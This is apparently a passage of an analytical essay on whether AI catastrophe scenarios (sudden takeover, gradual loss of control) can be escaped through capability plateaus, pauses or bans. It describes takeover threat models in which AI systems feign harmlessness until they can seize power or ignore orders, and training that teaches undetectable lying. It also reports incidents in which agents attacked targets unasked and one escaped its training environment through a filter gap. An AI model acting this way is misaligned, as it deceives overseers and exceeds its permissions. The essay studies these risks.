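In Kasirzadeh's *accumulative* risk, smaller harms weaken society until a trigger brings it down. This sounds similar, and some writers treat the two as the same. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control in her terms and illustrates it with Kulveit and colleagues' scenario.

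The difference is clearest in how the scenarios end. Kasirzadeh's is set in 2040, when fake videos and tailored propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices have become entry points for criminals, surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, governments can't coordinate because trust has broken down, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Civilisation collapses, and neither people nor AI are in control. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, the power stays on and the economy may be growing quickly, but it no longer serves people.

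The two stories therefore have different requirements. Kasirzadeh's requires closely connected systems, a steady loss of resilience, a trigger, and damage too great to repair. It doesn't require AI that can replace most workers, so it could happen with less capable AI. A future might avoid both catastrophes in the two-case argument and still be vulnerable to this one.

The argument is weakest on whether the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can now spread across the world, but much weaker evidence that the world couldn't recover from one, because supply chains and most economies did recover.

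### Slow takeoff can end in sudden takeover

Takeoff, a change in what AI can do, can happen at a different speed from takeover, a change in who holds power. Carlsmith thinks a rapid takeoff, a jump in capability or a large lead for one group could each affect the danger, but he doesn't assume any of them in his argument.

Christiano's 2019 essay describes how a slow build-up could end abruptly. In it, society first uses AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure. A police force, for example, can reduce reported crimes by preventing crimes, or by suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. AI can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever ones improve the figures. People correct the worst results for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to understand. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. This gradual loss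 of control adds to Kulveit and colleagues' account by showing that institutions can still appear to serve people after they have stopped doing so.

Meanwhile, some AI systems in this world may be seeking influence. At first, their best strategy is to be useful and look harmless, because people could still shut them down. Eventually, society depends so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many failed at once. The influence-seeking systems then gain more by preparing for the aftermath of a breakdown than by cooperating, even though their abilities may have changed very little. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures from which people never recover. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order one day and find that their automated forces ignore it.

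This outcome can meet all four conditions for a sudden takeover even though people had years to prepare. The AI systems become able to win partly because people give them so many jobs. Systems built in similar ways may also share the same faults, so having many of them does not guarantee that some will defend people.

People are less likely to respond too late in a slow takeoff, but Carlsmith gives several reasons why years of warnings might not be enough. Training that punishes a system for lying may teach it to tell only lies that nobody will detect. More capable systems are better at predicting what people will catch, so incidents may become rarer even if the problem remains. Some companies or governments may go ahead despite the evidence. He compares this to climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, but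 emissions continued. Christiano adds that if developers deal well with small failures, the world may never see a medium-sized one that would prompt a serious response.

A single project could also pull ahead without a fast takeoff. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blogger's notes on Bostrom's book, quotes him saying that rapid growth after crossover makes the leading project more likely to gain a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast". A lead of a few months matters more when AI improves a lot in those months.

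A fast takeoff can also happen without a sudden takeover. Suppose a company's AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a weekend, but does not seek power and does whatever its users ask. Firms and governments might then spend the next thirty years handing their decisions to it. Premise 2 would be false, but people could still lose control because, as Kulveit and colleagues emphasise, institutions can drift away from serving people even if every AI system follows its instructions. Every case therefore needs testing against both sets of conditions, whatever the speed of takeoff.

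### Would people fight back?

Jedlička finds it implausible that society would slide into either of the gradual catastrophes without serious opposition. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička accepts that the early revolts often had little lasting effect, but many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who may be better at organising. He imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost jobs or independence to it. He also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European Union has strong traditions of workers' rights and social security, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict AI directly.

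People may react to AI before it causes the harm they fear. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a sharp break in society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity, the arrival of AI that transforms everything. The social break would come before the technological one and might replace it, because the belief that overwhelming AI is coming could provoke a reaction strong enough to prevent it. Belief has the opposite effect in a bank run, where customers who expect a sound bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail.

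Jedlička exaggerates in complaining that the gradual scenarios include only harmful feedback. Kasirzadeh draws her path to collapse as a zigzag to allow for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice and coordinate. They also expect AI surveillance and automated forces to make revolt much harder. Jedlička does identify a gap, though, because neither paper examines in any detail when resistance would succeed.

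The best reply to Jedlička is that competition may punish people who resist. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who refuse to replace people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Christiano thinks some states may slow down, but he expects them to quickly fall behind economically and militarily. If so, protests could succeed in a dozen countries and change little, because power would move to the countries where they failed. Jedlička's point about different regions would then support his opponents' case, since the least cautious region would set the pace.

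This reply is strongest when one country or company resists alone, and weaker if the main competitors all hold back, whether because of agreements and bans or because each faces frightened voters. Carlsmith notes that countries have largely avoided human cloning, and that fewer have acquired nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950. Regulation and legal liability may also have stopped drug companies from abandoning safety despite intense competition. None of these is a close match for AI. Cloning people, for example, offers a country little economic or military advantage, while highly capable AI might offer a great deal. The reply also relies heavily on the word "eventually". A country can be poorer than its neighbours for generations without losing its independence, so falling behind leads to displacement only if the gap grows large enough for others to coerce it or buy up what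 it needs.

Resistance could also make a sudden takeover more likely. Christiano expects an unrecoverable failure to come during a period of vulnerability such as a war, and the upheavals Jedlička describes could create such a period. A society that fights over AI may avoid drifting into dependence but still give power-seeking systems an opportunity to take over. Jedlička says the outcome of resistance can't be known in advance, a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades, and events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt came.

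### The conditions together

A case escapes the two-case argument if it doesn't meet at least one condition for sudden takeover and at least one for gradual loss of control. Those conditions also have to stay unmet. If AI can't replace most workers in 2030 but can in 2040, people have only gained ten years.

| Catastrophe | Condition | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | Ability | AI systems could defeat the human opposition they would actually face |
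| | Disposition | They would try to take power if they had the chance |
| | Late response | They become able to win before people correct or contain them |
| | No effective rival | No comparably powerful group, human or AI, defends people |
| Gradual loss of control | Dependence | Institutions serve people largely because they need them |
| | Replacement | AI removes that need across most of the economy, culture and the state |
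| | Competition | Those who keep people in charge lose out to those who don't |
| | Irreversibility | By the time people want to take control back, they can't |

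## Capability plateaus

Both catastrophes require AI to reach a certain level of capability, so AI that stopped improving early enough would cause neither. Whether a plateau is an exception to the two-case argument depends on its *height*, meaning how capable AI is when growth stops relative to the danger threshold, and on its *duration*.

### Height and duration

Suppose AI improves for another three years, until it can do much routine office work with people checking its results, and then never improves further. It can't run a farm or a hospital, and it couldn't defeat an army. Neither fast nor slow takeoff covers this low, lasting plateau, because AI never gains the ability that a sudden takeover requires, and institutions continue to need people.

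If the plateau is low but temporary, someone finds a better method after, say, twenty years, growth resumes, and people face the same dangers as before. The twenty extra years of safety research and lawmaking could help a great deal, but the delay doesn't refute the argument about those dangers.

AI might instead stop improving for good once it matches the best people at every kind of work. Nobody would build a superintelligence, but firms could still replace their staff with cheaper machines, and Kulveit and colleagues assume little more about the technology than that. Whether people lost control would depend on other conditions, such as what the systems were disposed to do and whether competition forced everyone to use them. If the plateau were temporary, it would carry the same dangers while it lasted, and those of more capable systems would follow. During the pause, institutions might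 adapt or become more dependent on AI.

Only a low and lasting plateau clearly falls outside both fast and slow takeoff, and even then the level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous may fall. Carlsmith compares an AI system's ability with the strength of its opposition, which can weaken. Christiano describes systems that gain power because society gives them more jobs, though their abilities hardly change. Factories could also keep making chips after research stopped improving AI, so the number of systems would grow even if each was no more capable than before. A plateau that is safe in 2030 might therefore be dangerous in 2060. Even a low plateau would not protect against the breakdown of society that Kasirzadeh describes.

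The two-case argument sets no date for its conclusion, so strictly speaking a plateau has to last as long as people do to escape it. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a period of a few thousand years. They define a *technical plateau* as a case where scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten human survival. They count three outcomes as a failure to survive: extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. This leaves out a world that AI systems govern while people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Kulveit and colleagues would probably call that world a catastrophe, so a plateau that meets Cappelen and colleagues' definition could still be too high to escape the two-case argument.

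### Reasons to expect a plateau

One reason to expect a plateau is that present methods may be too limited. Cappelen and colleagues report that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and others think enlarging language models won't teach them to plan, so human-level AI will need a fundamentally different design. This view supports a lasting plateau only if nobody ever finds that design. It has also become harder to defend, because AI systems now complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, and such tasks are hard to do without some planning.

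Another reason is a shortage of data. Language models learn from text that people have written, and the supply grows slowly. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI projected that developers would be training on roughly the whole stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Late that year, journalists reported disappointing gains from the largest new models, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that this way of training would end because there is only one internet. Commentators began to speak of a "data wall". Text written by AI did not look like a solution, since researchers had found that models trained on other models' output could get worse.

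Developers made further progress by shifting more effort to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. This needs no new human text if a computer can check the answers, as it often can in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI found that progress then sped up on three measures of capability. The acceleration was concentrated in those two subjects, and Epoch AI warned that gains may have been smaller in work that is harder to check. The forecast about text may still prove right, but it was wrong to infer that a shortage of text would stop progress as a whole.

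A more philosophical argument is that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep going up. Learning, reasoning, language and creativity may not add up to one thing, in which case AI could beat people at many tasks without there being any general superintelligence to reach. Cappelen and colleagues mention Bostrom's reply that a being with ordinary human thoughts running a trillion times faster would be superintelligent in a clear sense. But neither catastrophe depends on intelligence being a single quantity. Carlsmith's requires only that AI systems outperform people at some tasks that bring power, and Kulveit and colleagues' requires only that AI replace people in one role after another. The argument may show that "superintelligence" is a poor term, but it gives no reason to think AI will stop below the danger threshold.

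A separate claim is that capability keeps rising but has a *diminishing practical effect*. In weather forecasting, for example, small errors in measuring today's weather grow as the forecast extends further ahead. Suppose they double every two days. Measurements a thousand times as precise would then extend the forecast by about twenty days, since a thousand is about ten doublings. Measurements a million times as precise as the original ones would add only another twenty days. If most activities that bring power were like this, a system far more intelligent than any person might have only a modest advantage. Tests of AI would show no plateau, even though its effects on the world had levelled off.

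A capability plateau would give some protection against a sudden takeover by one vastly superior system. It would give less protection in direct competition, where a small advantage can be enough, as when a slightly better product takes most of a rival's customers. It would barely affect gradual loss of control, because an employer replaces a worker when a machine does the same job more cheaply, even if the machine isn't cleverer than the worker.

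### Three challenges to the technical plateau

Cappelen and colleagues argue that recursive self-improvement could take AI past the level of capability at which a plateau would be safe. AI already does part of the research that self-improvement would require. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company's systems could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

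There is also evidence that this help has sped up progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied the question inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent more. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

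Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would block any large speed-up. But he thinks the shortage could still matter later, and that some better methods may only work in larger training runs. Self-improvement helps more with some plateaus than with others. If progress would slow because there are too few good researchers, automation supplies more of them. If there is a hard limit on what any method can achieve, faster research only gets AI to that limit sooner.

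The next challenge is that AI may be dangerous without passing human level. Cappelen and colleagues imagine millions of human-level systems in control of large parts of the economy and of weapons, and suggest that strategic competition between them and people could end in destruction. Someone who accepts this can still expect a plateau, but AI would have to level off below human level for the plateau to keep people safe. The example is less decisive for sudden takeover than it looks, because it assumes that people have already put the systems in charge of weapons. It is very strong for gradual loss of control, since that scenario requires large numbers of cheap human-level workers.

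Cappelen and colleagues also argue that such systems are probably near. They cite scaling laws, the finding that language models become predictably more accurate with more computing power, and evidence that larger models also acquire new abilities. They accept that limits of method and data might slow AI for decades, but doubt that these limits would hold for millennia. This is a good reply to someone who expects a permanent plateau, but a plateau could still outlast everyone now alive, and many readers would care more about that.

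### What METR's time horizons measure

Scaling laws don't measure how much useful work a model can do. The best-known evidence on that is METR's measurement of *time horizons*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length means how long the task typically takes a person with relevant expertise. Length here is a measure of difficulty, so a system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

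METR times people on a set of tasks, lets each AI system attempt every task several times, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the system's 50% horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is much shorter if the work has to be reliable. In a March analysis, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over an hour.

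The best 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The long-run doubling time had been six to seven months, and in January METR (2026) estimated 131 days, or 4.3 months, for the period since 2023. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons grow about tenfold each year. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* noted a similar pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

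Individual horizon estimates are very imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's older set had about 230 tasks and none longer than 30 hours, so few were hard enough to test the best models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a test has too few hard tasks, its results can't show whether AI has stopped improving or the test has become too easy. Cotra's forecasts show how misleading the noise can be. In January she guessed that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and in March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she felt that her forecasts for software had been much too conservative. The November figure was close to her original guess, although it comes from different tasks.

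The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had already passed the easier range by March 2025, so it can't explain the growth since then.

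### What the tasks leave out

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. In a January post, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The human times come from people new to each problem, and an employee who knew the project would often be quicker. Projects that last months usually require collaboration, so few of them resemble longer versions of these tasks.

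The November update added some work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

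Results from inside AI companies are mixed too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in *inference*, the running of trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with extrapolations of METR's chart. For September, one extrapolation implied that AI could complete 27-hour tasks 80% of the time. OpenAI's central estimate for its own work, at the same success rate, was about 12 minutes, or 1/133 as long.

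Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation, since METR's own November measurement was 27 hours at 50% reliability, a much easier standard than 80%. Still, Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmark results overstate what AI can do reliably in a real job. It is weaker evidence for a plateau, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew between June and October, though much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

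### What a trend can show about a later plateau

Growth that is heading for a ceiling often follows an S-shaped curve, and the early part of such a curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth. In the standard version, the growth rate at any moment is the unrestricted rate multiplied by (1 − x ÷ L), where x is the current level and L is the ceiling. Suppose horizons would double every 3.6 months without a ceiling, and that they now stand at 27 hours:

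| Ceiling on the time horizon | Doubling time at 27 hours |
|---|---|
| 40 hours | 11 months |
| 270 hours | 4.0 months |
| 2,700 hours | 3.6 months |
| None | 3.6 months |

A ceiling of 40 hours would already have caused an obvious slowdown, so the trend is good evidence against a plateau just above the present level on this kind of task. A ceiling of 270 hours, only three to four doublings away, would have lengthened the doubling time by less than two weeks, which is too little to detect. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting S-shaped curves to its data, since very small changes in the early measurements produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. Growth could also stop without slowing first, for example if developers suddenly ran out of something they needed.

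The same data can't rule out faster growth. METR's January post notes that AI able to do everything people do would have no maximum task length, so horizons might eventually grow faster than exponentially. In one prominent forecasting model, fully automated coding can arrive anywhere between 2028 and 2050, depending on the assumption about how this happens.

It is also unclear where the danger threshold would lie on METR's scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does. A test can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Doubling the time horizon might bring AI much closer to being able to replace most workers, or hardly any closer. Both "AI is improving exponentially" and "AI is hitting a wall" are therefore harder to establish than people reading the charts tend to assume.

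Steady improvement in AI rules out the lowest plateaus but not higher ones, because people would keep the models they already have if growth stopped. Anyone who relies on a low and lasting plateau must now believe that growth will stop somewhere between the systems of late 2026 and the danger threshold, and that no later discovery will restart it. The best current support for a stop in that range is AI's weakness at physical work and at tasks that depend on judgement. The belief that growth would not restart has much less support, since the most recent forecast that progress would stall failed when developers found another way to train their models.

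## Progress stalled by politics, money or materials

A stall caused by law, public opposition, or a shortage of money, chips or energy lasts only as long as its cause, whereas the scientific limit behind a plateau might hold for ever, whatever people want. Whether a stall falls outside the two-case argument therefore depends on how its cause would end.

Cappelen and colleagues imagine a borderline case in which AI research struggles because it lacks funding and the researchers' own norms discourage it. They leave readers to decide how to classify it. Under the definitions used here, it is a stall, because funding and a change in those norms would restart the research.

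### Shortages of money, chips and energy

The largest AI companies depend on investors. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion of private funding in late September. If investors lost confidence, companies would have to cut back on their most expensive training runs. Funding for AI dried up in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, but it came back both times. A future crash would probably also end, once chips became cheaper or a government decided to pay.

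A chip shortage could be more abrupt. Large models need specialised chips that are very hard to make, and most of the advanced ones come from Taiwan, so a war or an earthquake there could interrupt the supply for years. But developers would keep the chips they already had and could learn to use them more efficiently. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from more efficient use of computing power. If so, a chip shortage would slow progress without stopping it.

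Energy is a similar constraint because power stations and grid connections take years to build, but companies can build their own generators or move to a country with spare power. Such shortages could delay AI by years, perhaps a decade or two. It's hard to see how one could last for centuries unless the world became much poorer.

Public opposition can also slow AI directly, as when residents block a data centre. But it would stop progress everywhere only if it led to laws in every country able to build advanced AI. The revolt against AI that Jedlička describes is one way such laws could come about.

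### A ban lasting thousands of years

Cappelen and colleagues use the term *cultural plateau* for a future in which people ban research that would make AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival. To meet their standard of survival, the ban has to last a few thousand years. If a ban had a 1% chance of collapsing each year and nobody could restore it, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need a yearly risk of collapse below 0.07%.

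The ban would also need a clear line between what is allowed and what is forbidden. Governments could allow present systems and forbid human-level ones, but nobody knows exactly where human level begins, and developers could approach it gradually. Cappelen and colleagues also consider banning all machine learning, or even programming languages. Those bans would be clearer, but people would have to give up far more. A less drastic option is to monitor the specialised chips, or to stop making the most powerful ones.

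Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to any such ban. One is that people would have to **agree on the danger**. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in 2024 that there was no emergency, only "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in". But by September 2026, Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down, partly because AI has begun to speed up its own development. He also cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents (about 1,200 of them, according to Stan) attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet.

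Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. But a ban would need government support, and Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Donald Trump believes fears about AI are overblown.

**Private incentives** are the second obstacle. Whoever builds the best AI can earn a fortune, and many engineers enjoy the work for its own sake. The temptation to keep going also grows as people rely more on AI at work and at home, because they would lose more by halting it. Basu describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic sets out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees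 with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the company that is winning the competition set the rules.

The third obstacle is a **race in which nobody can stop alone**. A developer who carries on keeps the profits and shares the danger with everyone else, while stopping would mean giving up those profits and still facing the danger that rivals create. Every developer could therefore carry on even if they would all prefer that everyone stopped.

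OpenAI paused its frontier training in the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September, after an agent slipped through a gap in a network filter and contacted a chatbot outside its isolated training environment. OpenAI later said this second pause came "at a real competitive cost". AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic, meanwhile, was speeding up. Trump cited competition between countries as a reason not to slow down, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China and meant to stay ahead.

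### Accidents, treaties and taboos

Cappelen and colleagues describe three ways a ban might still happen. Humanity might reflect on the danger and decide to stop, much as it ended chattel slavery. Advanced AI systems might persuade people to stop, perhaps because they did not want to improve themselves. Or accidents might frighten everyone into acting. An accident could make agreement easier, and could also ease the race by giving all sides an obvious thing to ban.

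An accident has this effect only if it is large, clearly the fault of AI, and hard to blame on a detail engineers can fix. The incidents of 2026 met only the second condition. Amodei notes that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes of the September escape, and that the company then blocked the gap at two separate layers. It also planned to replace the training run with one that had stronger safeguards. The problem looked fixable, so it's unsurprising that it led to a pause at one company and no ban.

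Larger accidents have changed the course of other technologies. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and Three Mile Island and Chernobyl made nuclear reactors much harder to build. But airlines already had aeroplanes to replace airships, and France and China kept building reactors after the United States had almost stopped. Cars kill over a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, yet governments have banned neither cars nor most of the devices that pollute. Cappelen and colleagues concede that none of their successful examples has held back a technology for nearly a thousand years.

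They suggest two models for enforcement. One is the international ban on chemical weapons, which shows that rival powers can agree to give up a weapon and let inspectors into factories, even though many of the chemicals involved also have peaceful uses. AI may be easier to inspect in one respect, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of chips in data centres that are hard to hide. That advantage will shrink as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

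The comparison with the chemical weapons ban fails because countries would have to give up more to ban advanced AI. Armies have other weapons that do most of what chemical weapons do, whereas a country that gave up advanced AI might lose medicines, economic growth and military strength. The chemical weapons ban can also survive some cheating. Syria used chemical weapons during its civil war, but the treaty still stands and most countries still comply. If the people who want to ban advanced AI are right about the danger, a single successful violation of an AI ban might cause a catastrophe.

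The other model is the taboo against human cloning and eugenics. A taboo can work without inspectors, because scientists who share it won't do the research and their colleagues would shun anyone who did. Eugenics was respectable in many countries a century ago, which suggests that a taboo can form even after a practice has become common. It also suggests that attitudes can change a lot in a hundred years, which is a problem for a ban that has to last for thousands. AI researchers have no such taboo. Most of them see making AI more capable as the purpose of their work, and the rewards for defying a taboo are far greater in AI than in cloning.

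### Proposals, promises and laws in late 2026

AI companies' plans from late 2026 fall well short of a ban. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may get. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

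They suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability p to the word (or part of a word) that actually comes next. Then:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum permitted perplexity.

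Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thinks perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning, so a limit would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The objection is strong because developers responded to the shortage of human text by using more reinforcement learning.

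In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation for compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and some control over the general pace of development. He calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

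Some companies have moved from proposals to commitments. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and has begun to do so. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. But giving evaluators access doesn't always inform the public, because the race that makes checking necessary also gives companies a reason to keep the results secret. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company explained its many redactions as a way to avoid helping other developers go faster.

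On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) points out that it creates no legally binding rules. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had also agreed that month to share information about the dangers of AI.

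California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models create. Both laws are binding, but neither, as passed, limits how capable a model may be. American export controls come closer to doing so because they restrict China's access to advanced chips, but their purpose is to keep the United States ahead.

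Even if all these proposals became law, AI would probably keep improving. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting, and that progress "will still seem fast". The laws would make takeoff slower and perhaps safer, which might make premise 2 or premise 3 false. They would not prevent takeoff, so they would not affect premise 1.

### Does a pause store up progress?

Critics of a pause argue that it could make the eventual takeoff faster. If a law stops companies from training better models, but factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods, the first training run after the pause can use all the chips and methods that have accumulated. People who study AI call this accumulation an *overhang*.

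Suppose the supply of chips grows by a factor of c each year, and better methods multiply what each chip can achieve by a factor of m each year. After a pause of T years, developers can train a model with (c × m)^T times as much effective computing power as before. If c and m are both 2, they can use 16 times as much after a two-year pause.

With an overhang, dangerous AI arrives on the same date as it would have without the pause, but people lose the generations of models in between, whose failures might have served as warnings and given developers a chance to correct their methods. A slow takeoff could then become a fast one, replacing the danger in premise 3 with the danger in premise 2.

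The calculation also assumes that chips and methods keep improving as usual, which is unlikely. Companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train on them, and researchers need to experiment on large models to find out which ideas work. The size of the overhang also depends on how the pause is designed. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the forecasters at AI Futures Project, warns that an international agreement could leave large amounts of computing power idle as "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff if the agreement broke down. The group has therefore suggested "mutually assured compute destruction", so that the chips would not outlast the agreement. A pause that covered the production of chips as well as their use would leave less computing power idle.

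The main reply to the overhang argument is that people can use the time a pause gives them. Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the faults that worry him, and he believes another year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. Governments could also train inspectors and learn how to enforce limits. In an illustrative example from AI Futures Project, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75% at full speed and about 40% under strict risk limits. A slowdown could therefore be well worth having and still leave a great deal of danger.

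The time a pause gains depends on which countries join it. AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States stopped alone, China would take about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. An agreement between the two countries could provide years, potentially decades, which might be long enough to solve the technical problems. If it isn't, the two-case argument applies again when the agreement ends.

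### A pause in training is not a pause in use

Even a permanent stall can end in catastrophe if it begins too late. The simplest option that AI Futures Project considers is to make companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. That would stop the training of new models while still giving the companies an income. It would also put as much AI as possible into offices, shops and government departments. OpenAI's September pause was similar on a small scale, since ChatGPT and the company's services for other developers kept running.

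A halt in training, like a plateau, gives real but incomplete protection against sudden takeover. Gradual loss of control depends much more on how AI is used. If AI could already replace most workers when training stopped, the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe could still happen in full over the next fifty years without any new models.

Shortages of chips and energy make AI labour more expensive, so people can compete with machines for longer. A training ban might make it cheaper, because companies could use their research chips to serve customers. For someone who worries mainly about gradual loss of control, expensive electricity may therefore be more helpful than a pause in research.

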